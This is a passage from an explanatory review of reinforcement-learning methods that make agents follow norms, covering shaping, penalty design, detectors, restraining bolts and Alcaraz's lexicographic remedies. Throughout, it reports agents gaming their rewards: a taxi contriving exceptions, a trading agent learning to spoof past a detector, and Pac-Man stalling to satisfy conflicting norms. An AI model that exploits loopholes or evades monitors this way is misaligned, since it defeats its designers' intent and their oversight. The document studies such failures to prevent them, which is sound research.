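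If avoidance is already optimal, a remedy has to change which policy is best, so it gives up the guarantee of potential-based shaping. Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based terms are the only additions to the reward that are safe in every environment. Any other addition may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Taxi-B changes the rewards in a way that falls outside the safe form. Removing the penalty for empty steps is equivalent to adding 1 point for each of them, and nothing later subtracts those points. In Taxi-A, waiting one more step lost a point and could prevent a loss of at most half a point, so on plain totals the taxi had no reason to wait for the exception. Removing the penalty made waiting worthwhile.

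The theorem covers only the best policy, which agents don't always learn. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) analyses an agent that has to cross a space containing lava, with a potential that rises as the agent gets closer to the goal. The theorem holds here, but the shaping rewards mislead the agent along the way. Halfway to the goal, the best forward step earns a shaping reward of at most 0.12, while a step into the lava earns 0.5, because dying ends the game and resets the negative potential to zero. Over a whole game, dying and reaching the goal earn the same total shaping reward, so only the task reward tells them apart.

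This matters for the taxi because waiting does not appear to be the best policy with a discount factor of 0.99. If the taxi waits because of a learning error, potential-based shaping might correct it, for instance by raising the potential as the taxi approaches the black passenger. Shaping might also make the problem worse.

### Three ways to charge for avoidance

If waiting is worth up to 4.5 points, as it would be for a taxi trained without a discount, a designer could penalize the waiting, any use of the exception, or only the use of an exception that the taxi itself brought about. All three penalties can remove the gain, but each would also penalize different innocent behaviour. Each penalty would be part of the task reward, and violations would still rank above the task reward.

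A penalty for waiting has to exceed half a point for each step the taxi spends empty. That is enough for a wait of any length, because each extra step turns at most one slow move into a fast one. The penalty in Taxi-A is one point per step, twice that threshold, and Alcaraz reports that the taxi does not wait for evening there. This result is consistent with the calculation but doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because Taxi-A also lacks the reward for collecting a passenger.

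The penalty for delay also applies to waiting that has a good purpose. Alcaraz thinks a tram at a busy stop should stay for more passengers, but with the penalty it will leave as soon as the expected reward from more passengers is less than the penalty for waiting. A taxi not yet in service is penalized for a wait it can't avoid.

A penalty for delay also works only if the agent creates the exception by delaying. An agent that wastes electricity to qualify for cheap purchases from the grid loses no time. Pac-Man already loses 1 point per move, but it still gains a net 190 points by eating a scared orange ghost ten moves away. The penalty would have to exceed 20 points per move to make that trip a net loss, and Pac-Man would then lose points on nearly every 10-point food pellet it collected.

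Penalizing any use of the exception is more general. Each fast move saves the taxi half a point, so a penalty of more than half a point per fast move, or a single penalty of more than 4.5 points for the journey, removes the gain. The penalty applies whatever made the taxi late, so the designer doesn't have to know the cause, but a taxi held up by an accident is penalized too. It saves the same half point per move as a taxi that waited on purpose, so it will also drive slowly, which makes the exception useless.

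This kind of penalty can still deter contrived uses of an exception without deterring genuine ones, if the genuine uses are worth much more. For example, if the car whose only road is blocked gets 100 points for reaching its destination, a 5-point penalty for driving on the pavement still leaves it 95, so it makes the trip. The same penalty would stop the taxi from speeding.

A penalty for using an exception deters the agent only if it exceeds what the agent gains, and that gain may not match how good the agent's reasons are. If Pac-Man gains 200 points by contriving an exception, a penalty below 200 won't stop it. A penalty above 200 would, but it would also apply when a ghost has cornered Pac-Man and the exception is meant to let it eat the ghost.

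The third charge applies only when the agent uses an exception that it caused, so a taxi delayed by an accident isn't charged. It needs to be the same size, half a point per fast move or 4.5 points per journey. The required size doesn't depend on how reliably the agent can cause the exception. If dawdling makes the taxi late only half the time, the expected gain and the expected charge are both halved.

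This is the closest of the three to what Alcaraz means by norm avoidance, but it still gets some cases wrong. The household that shares its electricity with its neighbours causes its own low consumption, so it would be charged for then buying from the grid. If the charge exceeds the profit, the household stops buying, although Alcaraz considers the purchase legitimate. Conversely, a car that finds a road blocked by something else is not charged for using the pavement, even when it could have taken a detour. The charge also requires a way to compute who caused an exception, which neither of the other two needs.

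| Charge | Amount that removes the taxi's gain | Taxi delayed by an accident | Legitimate behaviour it also deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| For each step spent empty | More than 0.5 per step | Can still gain by speeding | Waiting for a good reason |
| For any use of the exception | More than 0.5 per fast move, or 4.5 per journey | No longer gains by speeding | Any use worth less than the charge |
| For using an exception the agent caused | The same | Can still gain by speeding | Using an exception the agent had good reason to cause |

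These amounts are small because the taxi's world is small and its prices are known. The designer of a real taxi would have to estimate the most that avoidance could earn, for exceptions that nobody has yet seen an agent exploit. An estimate that is too low leaves some avoidance profitable, and one that is too high deters more of the behaviour in the last column. The charges may not help if the agent waits because of an error in the estimated violations, because it considers reward only after comparing those estimates.

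### Why not put violations into the reward as well?

Alcaraz advises designers who penalise avoidance against penalising violations in the same way, which would give the agent one number to maximise. He considers combining the signals either by subtracting a penalty for each violation or by multiplying the reward by a factor that shrinks it.

He objects to subtraction because, if rewards have no upper limit, a large enough one will always outweigh the penalty. This is also the reason for ranking violations first. The objection is weaker when rewards are limited. In Taxi-B, a taxi can earn at most 150 points in a game, and one that drives about empty and breaks no rules scores zero. A penalty of 150 per violation would leave every rule-breaking game below zero on plain totals, so no violation would be worthwhile. A finite penalty also handles small risks better. A 1% chance of a violation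 would lower such an agent's expected score by 1.5 points, which it would accept for a 100-point delivery. An agent that strictly ranks violations first would give up the delivery if it could find any action with a lower risk.

Discounting is another reason to keep the reward and violation signals separate. Suppose an action earns 100 points now but makes a violation unavoidable 50 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 150 points for that violation counts for only about 91 points now, so the agent takes the action. A larger penalty would prevent this, but it too would fail if the violation were far enough away. With a separate estimate for violations, the designer can discount the reward and leave the violations undiscounted, which Alcaraz recommends for tasks of limited length.

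Multiplying a step's reward by zero when the agent violates a norm can encourage violations if the reward is negative. The penalty works as intended on a step that would have earned 100 points, because the agent earns nothing. But if the step would have lost 10 points, the violation erases that loss and leaves the agent better off.

In Taxi-A, nearly every step has a negative reward, so a taxi could score higher by speeding than by obeying the law. It could speed until its last move and lose no points, because each of those moves is a violation. If it then made the last move slowly and lawfully, it would collect 100 points minus 1, for a score of 99. A law-abiding taxi can score at most 79.

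Multiplying the reward by zero also makes two violations in the same step no worse than one. A factor between 0 and 1 avoids this problem because it is applied once for each violation, but it still turns a loss of 10 into a smaller loss.

The second problem disappears if the factor applies only to gains. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) trained a trading agent in a simulated stock market where it could profit by spoofing, which means misleading other traders with orders it intends to cancel. A detector rates how closely the agent's last 20 actions resemble spoofing, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the agent closes a profitable position, Byrd multiplies its reward by 1 minus the rating. With a rating of 0.9, a profit of 100 becomes 10, while a loss of 100 is unchanged.

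This formula has an advantage over a fixed penalty because the deduction grows with the profit. But it only reduces profits, so a spoofing attempt that loses money is penalized no more than an honest trade with the same loss. At a rating of 0.9, spoofing also still earns the agent a higher reward than honest trading if its profit is more than ten times as large.

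## Penalties triggered by detectors and rule monitors

The taxi example assumed the designer already knew which behaviour to penalise. In a larger system, some component has to check at every step whether the agent has misbehaved. This can be a detector trained on examples of bad behaviour or a monitor that compares the agent's actions with written rules. An agent that avoids a norm breaks no written rule, so a detector might seem the better choice.

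### A detector for spoofing

Byrd's spoofing study is an early test of a learned detector. Spoofers place orders they intend to cancel, but placing and cancelling orders are both legal, so no single action identifies them.

The simulated market had 500 traders who bid at random around a private valuation, 500 who traded when the price moved away from their own valuation, and 10 fast traders who predicted prices from the order book, the list of unfilled orders. Byrd added a hand-written spoofer that bought shares and then placed bids just below the best price. The fast traders treated these bids as real demand and pushed the price up. The spoofer then sold its shares and cancelled the bids.

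To train the detector, Byrd cut every trader's record into sequences of 20 actions, producing about 2.6 million sequences, 3.2% of them from the spoofer. A neural network learned to identify the spoofer's sequences using only the type of each action (order or cancel) and its direction (buy or sell). On sequences it had not trained on, it raised 36 false alarms and missed one case of spoofing.

He then replaced the spoofer with a Q-learning agent rewarded for profit. It could buy, sell, bid below the current price, cancel or refresh its bids, or do nothing. It learned to spoof without being steered towards it, because spoofing made the most money. The detector gave its behaviour an average rating of 0.755 out of 1.

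Byrd used the detector to correct the agent in two ways. One is the reward formula described earlier, which shrinks the profit from suspicious trades. The other changes how the agent chooses actions. The agent normally picks an action a with probability proportional to e^Q(s, a), so better actions are more likely. Before the agent chooses, Byrd tentatively adds each possible action to its recent history, has the detector rate the result, and multiplies Q(s, a) by 1 minus the rating.

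| Agent | Average detector rating | Mean daily profit | Mean daily profit of order-book traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to cancel orders | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Unrestricted | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Reduced reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Changed action choice | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

Byrd concludes that the two corrected agents made good profits without learning to spoof. However, he equates spoofing with a high detector rating, and the same detector guided the training. The last column gives some reason to doubt his conclusion, because the order-book traders, the ones spoofing hurts, lost nearly 50 times as much to the corrected agents as to the agent that couldn't spoof. The corrected agents may have spoofed occasionally or found a variant that the detector misses. Their bids may also have misled the other traders in a way nobody would call spoofing. A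 second detector, trained on different spoofers, would help distinguish these possibilities. Byrd acknowledges that his method can only inhibit behaviour the detector recognises.

The second method also has a flaw similar to the problem with multiplying negative rewards. If an action has a Q-value of −2 and a rating of 0.9, the multiplication raises its value to −0.2, so the agent becomes more likely to choose it. This affects only actions with negative Q-values.

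A detector of this kind could in principle catch norm avoidance, because it rates whole sequences of actions rather than checking whether each one is permitted. A taxi that drives around empty until evening and then speeds with a passenger produces a recognisable sequence. But the designer would need examples of avoidance to train the detector, and so would already have to know about the loophole. The detector would also need information about the taxi's circumstances. If it received only the taxi's moves, as Byrd's detector received only orders and cancellations, it could not distinguish a taxi circling to pass the time from one circling because of a closed road.

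### Text classifiers and reputations

In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid needing examples of each kind of misconduct. They used a classifier to rate written descriptions of actions in text-based games. The classifier was trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic in which Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well.

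In one game, a superhero can stop a bank robbery quickly by violence or more slowly by persuasion. An agent trained only on the task favoured violence, while two agents whose rewards were multiplied by the classifier's output almost always chose persuasion. In another game, a post office clerk loses points by helping customers, and those two agents hardly ever helped. A third agent, whose classifier adjusted its choice of action, did help, but it earned only about 40% of the highest task score observed. Byrd later adopted this way of using the classifier.

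The classifier judges one action at a time, so it can't detect when an innocent action is part of a plan. Of the 36 actions Al Nahian and colleagues list, "wait" had the second-highest average rating for good behaviour, after "call police". The classifier would probably not deter a taxi from waiting for evening. The ratings also depend on how the actions are worded. With one of three sets of descriptions of the same actions, the superhero mixed good and bad behaviour.

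Tracking an agent's reputation lets earlier misconduct affect its later rewards. In *HAVA*, Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) separate legal and safety rules from social norms, which their program learns from records of human behaviour. The program enforces the legal and safety rules by replacing a forbidden action with the closest permitted one. The agent can break social norms, but doing so lowers its reputation w, a number between 0 and 1. The program multiplies positive rewards by w and negative rewards by 2 − w. A bad reputation therefore shrinks gains and enlarges losses, so the agent can't erase its losses by violating norms.

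Each compliant step raises the agent's reputation, w, by α(e^w − 1) + 0.001, up to a maximum of 1, where the designer chooses α. With α = 10, a reputation of 0 takes four compliant steps to recover fully, rising to 0.001, 0.012, 0.141 and then 1.

This choice matters a lot in Varys and colleagues' first experiment, where an agent loses 1 point per step, earns 100 for reaching a goal, and is expected to keep off the lawn as a social norm. With α = 10, a short route across the lawn is worth 86 points because the agent restores its reputation just before it collects the 100 points, while a route around the lawn is worth 67. With α = 5, the agent's reputation is only 0.26 when it arrives, so the short route is worth 15. A third route that crosses less of the lawn remains the best until α falls to about 1.2. Quick forgiveness rewards an agent for misbehaving early, when it has little to lose.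 The agent exploits the timing of the penalty, but this differs from norm avoidance because the agent does violate the norm.

HAVA's written rules would not catch avoidance, since they only list which actions are permitted in the current state. Its learned norms might catch it if, for example, human taxi drivers rarely drive around empty with a passenger waiting nearby. An agent that did so would then be treated as behaving abnormally and lose reputation. But this penalty would apply whatever the reason for the delay, so it would have much the same drawbacks as a direct penalty for waiting.

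### Turning a norm into a penalty

*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) introduced the normative restraining bolt, a monitor built from explicit rules. It subtracts points from the reward when the agent violates a norm, but doesn't block any actions. The monitor is adapted from the restraining bolt, a 2019 method by Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues named after the device that controls droids in *Star Wars*.

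The test environment is a grid on which a merchant collects wood and ore and sells them at a market. Bandits attack it in dangerous areas, where it can fight, hand over its goods or try to escape. One norm requires the merchant to reach the market before sunset once it has been at home. The bolt enforces this in four steps:

1. The designer writes down what a violation is, using linear temporal logic over finite traces, a logic for describing sequences of events that come to an end. Here the formula is ♢(at home ∧ (¬at market U sundown)). The symbol ♢ means "eventually" and U means "until", so the formula is true if the merchant is at home at some point and does not visit the market between then and sunset.
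2. A program translates the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that moves between a few states as events happen. This one needs three: no duty, duty pending and violated. Being at home makes the duty pending, and visiting the market discharges it. If the sun sets while the duty is pending, the automaton moves to "violated".
3. The program adds the automaton's state to the agent's own. Q-learning estimates values from the current state, but the same square at the same hour can be harmless or costly depending on whether the merchant has already visited the market. The automaton's state supplies the part of the history that the agent needs.
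4. When the automaton reaches "violated", the program subtracts a penalty, in this case 50 points, and resets the automaton so that it can register another violation.

The trained merchant took a shorter and less profitable route that reached the market by sunset.

The reset matters when the agent can't avoid a first violation. In another test, one norm penalized the merchant by 5 for entering a dangerous area. A contrary-to-duty norm penalized it by 120 if bandits attacked it there and it didn't hand over its goods. The merchant was forced to go through one dangerous area, where it handed over its goods, and it then stayed out of the second. Without the reset, entering the second area would have brought no further penalty, and the merchant would have gone in to collect more resources.

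### Rewarding compliance or punishing violations

De Giacomo's original bolt rewards the agent for satisfying a formula, which causes trouble when the norm is conditional. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives the example of a norm that vehicles must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. A car on an empty road therefore satisfies the norm and collects a reward at every step, so it may learn to prolong its journey.

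Neufeld and colleagues prove with a small example that changing the size of the reward for compliance doesn't always help. A merchant starts in a dangerous area. It earns 50 points for collecting ore and 100 for selling it, and could earn the same from wood, but a norm forbids cutting wood. It also gets r points for every step without a violation. With a discount factor of 0.9, r has to exceed about 103 before leaving the wood alone is worthwhile. But the merchant can also stay in the dangerous area and make 15 failed attempts to escape, earning r for each, before it loses 50 points for its injuries. Leaving is better only if r is below about 60, so no value of r works.

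To see why, let v be 1 on a step with a violation and 0 on any other step. The reward for compliance is then r(1 − v) = r − rv, which is a bonus of r on every step and a penalty of r on each step with a violation. If all games have the same length, the bonus adds the same amount to every policy's total reward, so rewarding compliance and penalising violations favour the same behaviour. If the agent can make the game longer, the bonus gives it a reason to do so.

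A designer could instead reward compliance only when the norm is activated. That removes the bonus for doing nothing but gives the agent a reason to seek out situations that activate the norm. Suppose the care robot discussed earlier earns 6 points for an hour of cleaning. There is a patient on the floor of a bedroom, and helping takes the whole hour. The robot has three options:

| Signal from the norm | Clean the corridor | Enter the bedroom and help | Enter the bedroom and clean |
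|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| +10 for helping | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| −10 for ignoring a patient it finds | 6 | 0 | −4 |
| −10 for any patient left on the floor | −4 | 0 | −4 |

When the robot earns 10 points for each fallen patient it helps, it looks for patients on the floor, and it would gain by leaving floors wet if wet floors caused more falls. When it is instead penalized for ignoring a patient, it stays in the corridor, where the norm is never activated. Punishing violations thus removes the incentive to create emergencies but adds an incentive to stay away from them.

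The last row avoids both problems because the penalty depends on the patient's condition, not on whether the robot has found the patient. But it requires a monitor with information about patients the robot hasn't seen, and it would penalise the robot for falls it couldn't reach in time.

### Computing the penalties

The researchers chose the penalties for the 2024 bolts by trial and error. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) calculates them instead. The designer ranks the norms, and the program treats each one as a separate objective. An algorithm called convex hull value iteration first finds the policies that would be best under some combination of penalties. The program then picks the policy that respects the ranking and finds the smallest penalties that make that policy score higher than all the others.

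For example, suppose there is one norm and three policies. The first earns 60 points without a violation, the second earns 100 with one violation, and the third earns 110 with two. A penalty above 40 makes the first policy better than the second, and a penalty above 25 makes it better than the third. The program would therefore set the penalty just above 40.

In the main test, the merchant's first priority was to reach the market by sunset and its second was to keep out of dangerous areas, but the only way to the market led through one. The program set penalties of 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The lower-ranked norm had the larger penalty, presumably because the merchant gained more by breaking it. The merchant crossed the first dangerous area and avoided the second, even though the second route had more resources. When the ban on dangerous areas was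 the only norm, the merchant circled near its home until the game timed out.

Calculating the penalties took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory for two norms on a small grid. Neufeld and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal under these penalties has the fewest possible expected violations of the top-ranked norm. Among the policies that achieve this, it has the fewest expected violations of the second norm, and so on down the ranking.

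The proof uses a discounted count of violations, so later ones weigh less. With a discount factor of 0.9, two violations seven steps from now count as 0.96 of a violation now, so an agent that could choose between them would commit the two later violations. The guarantee also depends on training finding the best policy.

Even a guarantee of minimal violations does not rule out norm avoidance. Avoidance and straightforward compliance both produce no violations, so the agent chooses whichever earns more task reward, as it does under lexicographic selection.

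### Restraining bolts with neural networks

The ordered version stores values for every state in tables, which become too large in complex environments. In their 2026 work on deep reinforcement learning, Neufeld and colleagues replaced the tables with neural networks and tested the bolts in Pac-Man. They trained agents with both DQN, a version of Q-learning in which a network estimates the Q-values, and PPO, which adjusts the policy directly.

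Computing the exact penalties was no longer feasible, so for each set of norms the researchers tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000 and evaluated the resulting agents on both violations and game score. Because a strict ranking can make an agent abandon its task, they also loosened it so that a large improvement on a lower-ranked norm could outweigh a slight worsening on a higher-ranked one.

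The maze had 55 food pellets, two ghosts and two power pellets, and the highest possible score was 1,795. Without norms, the DQN agent ate 3.7 ghosts per game. With a norm against eating ghosts, it ate about 9 per 1,000 games. PPO agents ate slightly fewer, about 5 per 1,000 games. The DQN agent's average score fell from 1,490 to 869 because it no longer earned points for ghosts, but its win rate rose from 84% to 93%. These figures are averages over 20 trained agents that each played 10,000 games, so the evidence that bolts can suppress ordinary violations is fairly strong, at least in this game.

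The bolts also worked when the agent learned from images of the screen, but only for simpler norms. Training failed when one norm required Pac-Man to eat a ghost early in the game and another forbade eating ghosts at all. The researchers attribute this to the delay between failing to eat a ghost and being penalized for it.

### Exceptions and deadlines that the agent controls

The restraining bolts encode an exception as a reward that cancels a penalty. In the 2024 tests, the merchant lost 100 points for cutting wood but got them back if it wasn't already carrying wood. The monitor checks only whether the exception applies when the merchant cuts the wood, so the reward cancels the penalty no matter how the exception came to apply.

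The merchant can create this exception by dropping its wood. The trained merchant cut wood only once, but the environment penalises dropping goods anywhere except the market, and the researchers didn't test a small penalty. Suppose collecting wood earns 50 points, as in their smaller example, and the penalty for dropping it is 20. At every new tree, the merchant could drop its old load and cut a new one for a net gain of 30 points. It would then cut down every tree on its route without ever violating the norm.

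The designer could use the automaton's memory to close this loophole by defining a violation as cutting wood and then cutting it again later. Dropping the first load would make no difference, because the automaton would already have recorded the first cut. After each violation, the automaton would have to return to the state it was in just before. If it returned to the start instead, the merchant's third load would count as a first load and carry no penalty.

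In one test of the ordered version, the permission to cut wood began only after 15 steps, much like the taxi's permission to speed in the evening. The merchant passed one tree without cutting it and cut wood from another once the permission applied. It had little reason to wait, because the program leaves a suspended norm out of the action values until the norm takes effect. The taxi, however, could see a clock and learn the value of waiting. Hiding a scheduled exception from an agent may therefore weaken its incentive to wait, but this wouldn't work for exceptions that the agent creates itself.

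The Pac-Man tests included an exception that let the agent eat blue ghosts, but it had no condition for the agent to bring about. The agent could, however, control a deadline. One norm required it to eat a ghost before its score reached 100, and a second forbade it to eat ghosts. Pac-Man can comply with both, despite their apparent conflict, by eating no ghosts and keeping its score below 100.

The DQN agents missed the deadline in about 41% of games and ate an average of 0.09 ghosts per game. They must therefore have broken neither norm in at least half the games, so Pac-Man never reached 100 points in those games. Some of these probably ended in an early death. But dying costs 500 points, and if they had all ended that way, the average score would have been negative instead of 44. So in some games Pac-Man seems to have survived with a low score until the game stopped.

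Neufeld and colleagues report only that DQN agents had difficulty with this combination of norms, and poor training may well be the whole explanation. PPO agents with the same norms usually ate one ghost and carried on, and they won 82% of their games. Still, an agent that strictly minimised violations would have to stall, because stalling is the only way to break neither norm. The researchers' method discourages stalling only because it chooses penalties based partly on the game score.

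A designer could try writing a formula for avoidance itself. Temporal logic can express that a taxi drives around empty and later speeds with a passenger, so a bolt could penalise that sequence. This would penalise the taxi that waited for evening, but also one that drove around empty because nobody needed a ride. Whether the taxi was responsible for being late depends on what would have happened if it had acted differently, and the automaton that checks the formula reads only the journey the taxi actually made.

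## Ranking objectives and tracking who caused the exception

Unlike a restraining bolt's automaton, a Q-function has an estimate for every action available in a state, including those the agent rejects. A program that has learned how likely each action is to cause an exception can compare the agent's choice with the alternatives.

Alcaraz and colleagues presented a range of remedies in the 2025 paper that named norm avoidance, and Alcaraz's thesis sets out three, called Lex, Lex-C and Lex-O. So far they are the only remedies designed specifically for norm avoidance. All three extend the norm-guided agent. They still rank avoiding violations first and reward last, but they add other objectives in between, so reward no longer settles every tie between plans without violations.

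### Separate signals for compliance and defeat

The norm-guided agent's violation signal is 0 both when the agent complies and when it uses an exception. Alcaraz separates these cases by recording two facts about each norm at every step. The compliance signal C is 0 if the agent does what the norm says and −1 if it doesn't. The defeat signal D is −1 if an exception defeats the norm and 0 otherwise. The violation signal follows from these two:

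V = min(0, C − D)

| What the agent does | C | D | C − D | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies, and no exception applies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complies although an exception applies | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fails to comply, and no exception applies | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Fails to comply under an exception | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The minimum changes the result only when the agent complies although it doesn't have to. Without the minimum, the agent would earn a point for complying, which could cancel a real violation when the program adds up the signals. A norm that is not activated must also give C = 0, or the formula would count a violation of a rule that doesn't apply.

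An agent that avoids a norm is in the bottom row, where V is 0 but C is −1. The designer can't simply penalise C, because a car that drives on the pavement when its only road is blocked is in the same row. The program also has to track who caused the exception.

Lex-C and Lex-O use one more signal, G, which is 1 when a step completes a goal the designer has listed and 0 otherwise. Each goal has its own Q-function, which adds up this signal without discounting, so a distant goal counts as much as a near one. If the agent can complete the same task three times, the designer has to list it as three goals.

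### Passing back the worst value

Ordinary Q-learning adds the signals along a path together. For C, D and V, Alcaraz uses an update that keeps only the lowest value:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ min( x, max Q(s′, a′) ) − Q(s, a) ]

Here x is the signal for the current step, and each norm has its own Q-function for each signal. If x is −1, the estimate moves towards −1 whatever happens next. If x is 0, the estimate moves towards the best value the agent can still get from the next state. A single −1 therefore gives the whole path a value of −1, and any further −1s make no difference.

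The new update does not sum D over the steps of a journey, because a defeat usually lasts. For example, if an obstacle blocks the road before a car arrives, D is −1 at every step until the journey ends. Suppose the pavement route takes 4 steps and a detour takes 12. Sums would give the pavement a value of −4 and the detour −12, and the program would assign blame to the car for choosing the longer route, even though the obstacle had defeated the norm on either route. With the new update, both routes have a value of −1.

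Because the signals are always 0 or −1, Q_D converges to minus the probability that an exception will eventually defeat the norm, assuming the agent does all it can to prevent this after the current action. For example, a value of −0.3 means a 30% chance.

When outcomes are random, an agent that maximizes the minimum of its rewards may have to remember the earlier ones. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-step game in which the score is the lower of two rewards. The first reward is 1 or −1 at random. The agent can then take a gamble that gives a reward of 1 nine times in ten and −2 otherwise. After a first reward of 1, the gamble has an expected score of 0.7 and is the better choice. After a first reward of −1, its expected score is −1.1 and the other option is better, so the agent has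 to remember its first reward to choose well. Alcaraz's signals don't create this problem, because once a −1 has occurred, nothing the agent does later can change the minimum.

Robotics engineers use a calculation of the same form to keep machines out of dangerous states. In *CrossSafe* (2026), the safety value of a state is the lower of its own safety score and the best value the robot can reach from it. According to *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this kind of update is not a contraction over an infinite horizon, so repeated updates need not converge on a single answer. For example, if an agent can only loop through states where no exception applies, the right value for Q_D is 0, but a mistaken −1 also satisfies the update, so repeating the update never corrects it. The usual remedy is a discount factor, but Alcaraz instead assumes that every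 game ends.

When Q_V reflects only the worst violation, a taxi that must speed once before its trip ends already has a Q_V of −1, so speeding all the way looks no worse. Alcaraz lets designers add up violations instead if they want to limit how many occur or how long they last.

### Who caused the defeat

Alcaraz defines an agent as responsible for the defeat of a norm if it takes an action with a lower Q_D than some other available action. Suppose a tram that leaves a stop on time has a 10% chance of falling behind schedule later, and one that lingers has a 60% chance. Q_D is then −0.1 for leaving and −0.6 for lingering, so a tram that lingers is responsible for being late. A tram that leaves on time is not responsible, even if a breakdown then delays it, because it had no safer option.

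The program has to store this verdict because by the time the tram speeds, it is already late and every action has a Q_D of −1. Judged on those values alone, no tram would ever count as responsible. Alcaraz therefore gives the agent a marker for each norm, which changes to −1 when the agent takes an action that makes it responsible for the exception, and stays there.

The program can use the marker to compute C†, Alcaraz's signal for self-caused non-compliance, meaning non-compliance with a norm that the agent itself defeated. C† is −1 if the marker is −1 and Q_C for the chosen action is below 0, and it is 0 otherwise. The program can train on C† only after it has learned Q_C and Q_D.

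The marker complicates Q-learning, which bases its estimates on the current state. Two trams may be at the same place at the same time and equally late, one because it lingered and the other because it broke down. If the state doesn't include the marker, both trams share one estimate, which will be wrong for at least one of them. The restraining bolt solves a similar problem by adding its automaton's state to the agent's own. Adding a marker for each norm in the same way would double the number of states each time. Alcaraz writes only that the function "remembers", and his test cases are small enough that the agent's position may already be enough to determine how it got there.

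Under this definition, the taxi that waited for evening becomes responsible only when it picks up its passenger. An empty taxi never counts as late, so however long it waits, it can still avoid ever being late by never collecting anyone, and its Q_D stays at 0. But a taxi that an accident delayed until evening is just as responsible when it picks up its passenger, since it too could have left the passenger standing there.

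The definition also sets no minimum for how much an action must raise the risk. If leaving a minute later raises the risk of a delay from 10% to 10.1%, the tram counts as responsible for any delay that follows, including one caused by a breakdown an hour later. Learned estimates contain errors larger than that, so an agent could acquire the marker by accident.

Probabilities can miss deliberate interference as well. *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (2022) argues that the probability of an event under different policies doesn't fully capture whether an agent can manipulate it, and proposes checking whether an action reduces the expected number of steps until the event. Suppose every tram on a line will be late by evening whatever it does. Q_D is −1 for every action from the first stop onwards, so a tram that lingers in order to be late by noon is not responsible in Alcaraz's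 sense. Counting expected steps would identify this tram, because lingering makes it late sooner. Alcaraz suggests trying other definitions of responsibility, some of which may suit the law better.

### The three rankings

The methods differ in what they place between violations and reward:

| Priority | Norm-guided agent | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Violations | Violations | Violations | Violations |
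| 2 | Reward | Self-caused non-compliance | Self-caused non-compliance | Self-caused non-compliance without an excuse |
| 3 | | Reward | Goals reached | Goals reached |
| 4 | | | All non-compliance | All non-compliance |
| 5 | | | Reward | Reward |

For each norm-related objective, the program adds up the values for all the norms, so every norm counts equally. Alcaraz notes that a designer who wants some norms to take priority can weight the norms or rank them separately.

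Lex and the norm-guided agent behave differently in Case 3, where an agent may buy electricity from the national grid only if it has used less than its optimal amount from a shared pool. Alcaraz gives the agent three plans. The rewards here are invented, but they keep the order his results imply, with the outright violation earning the most.

| Plan | C | D | V | C† | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
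| Use the optimal amount and buy nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use slightly less, then buy | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 15 |
| Use the optimal amount and buy anyway | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 20 |

The norm-guided agent first rejects buying anyway because that is a violation. The two remaining plans tie on violations, so it compares their rewards and chooses the norm-avoiding plan, which is to use slightly less and then buy.

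Lex also begins by rejecting the violation. It then compares self-caused non-compliance. Using the optimal amount has a Q_D of 0 and using less has a Q_D of −1, so an agent that uses less is responsible for the exception, and its purchase gives a C† of −1. Lex rejects that plan and is left with using the optimal amount and buying nothing. It never compares rewards, so it would make the same choice however large the reward for the purchase was.

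### When something else creates the exception

Lex does nothing about an exception that the agent didn't cause. In Case 2, an obstacle blocks the road, but the car can reach its destination by a longer one. The norm against driving on the pavement is already defeated, whichever way the car goes, so no action makes the car responsible. With invented rewards again, the comparison looks like this:

| Plan | V | C† | Goals reached | C | Reward |
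|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the obstacle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive on the pavement | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 90 |
| Take the detour | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 60 |

The plans tie on violations and on non-compliance under exceptions the agent itself caused, so Lex chooses by reward and drives on the pavement. After the same tie, Lex-C compares goals, which rules out stopping. It then compares all non-compliance, regardless of who caused the exception, and takes the detour.

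If compliance were ranked above goals, a car with no detour would stop at the obstacle forever, because driving on the pavement would violate the norm. With goals ranked first, the car in Case 1 reaches its destination by driving on the pavement, as Alcaraz thinks it should.

The drawback of Lex-C is that the designer must supply a list of goals. Lex doesn't need one, which Alcaraz regards as a significant reduction in the expert knowledge required. A car using Lex-C will give up any amount of reward to complete a listed goal, while a task missing from the list affects the car's choices only through its reward.

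### An excuse for pursuing another goal

In Case 4, the agent uses less than its optimal amount of electricity because it shares electricity with its neighbours. It may then buy from the grid. Sharing and buying are both listed goals, but Lex-C only shares. Sharing made the agent responsible for the exception, so buying would give a C† of −1, and Lex-C compares C† values before it counts goals. Lex also shares without buying.

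Lex-O adds an excuse. When the agent takes an action, the program checks whether, for at least one listed goal, the action meets all of these conditions:

- No other action gives a better chance of reaching that goal.
- No other action leads to fewer expected violations.
- The expected self-caused non-compliance after the action is 0.

If it does, the agent earns an excuse, which it also remembers. Self-caused non-compliance then no longer counts against it.

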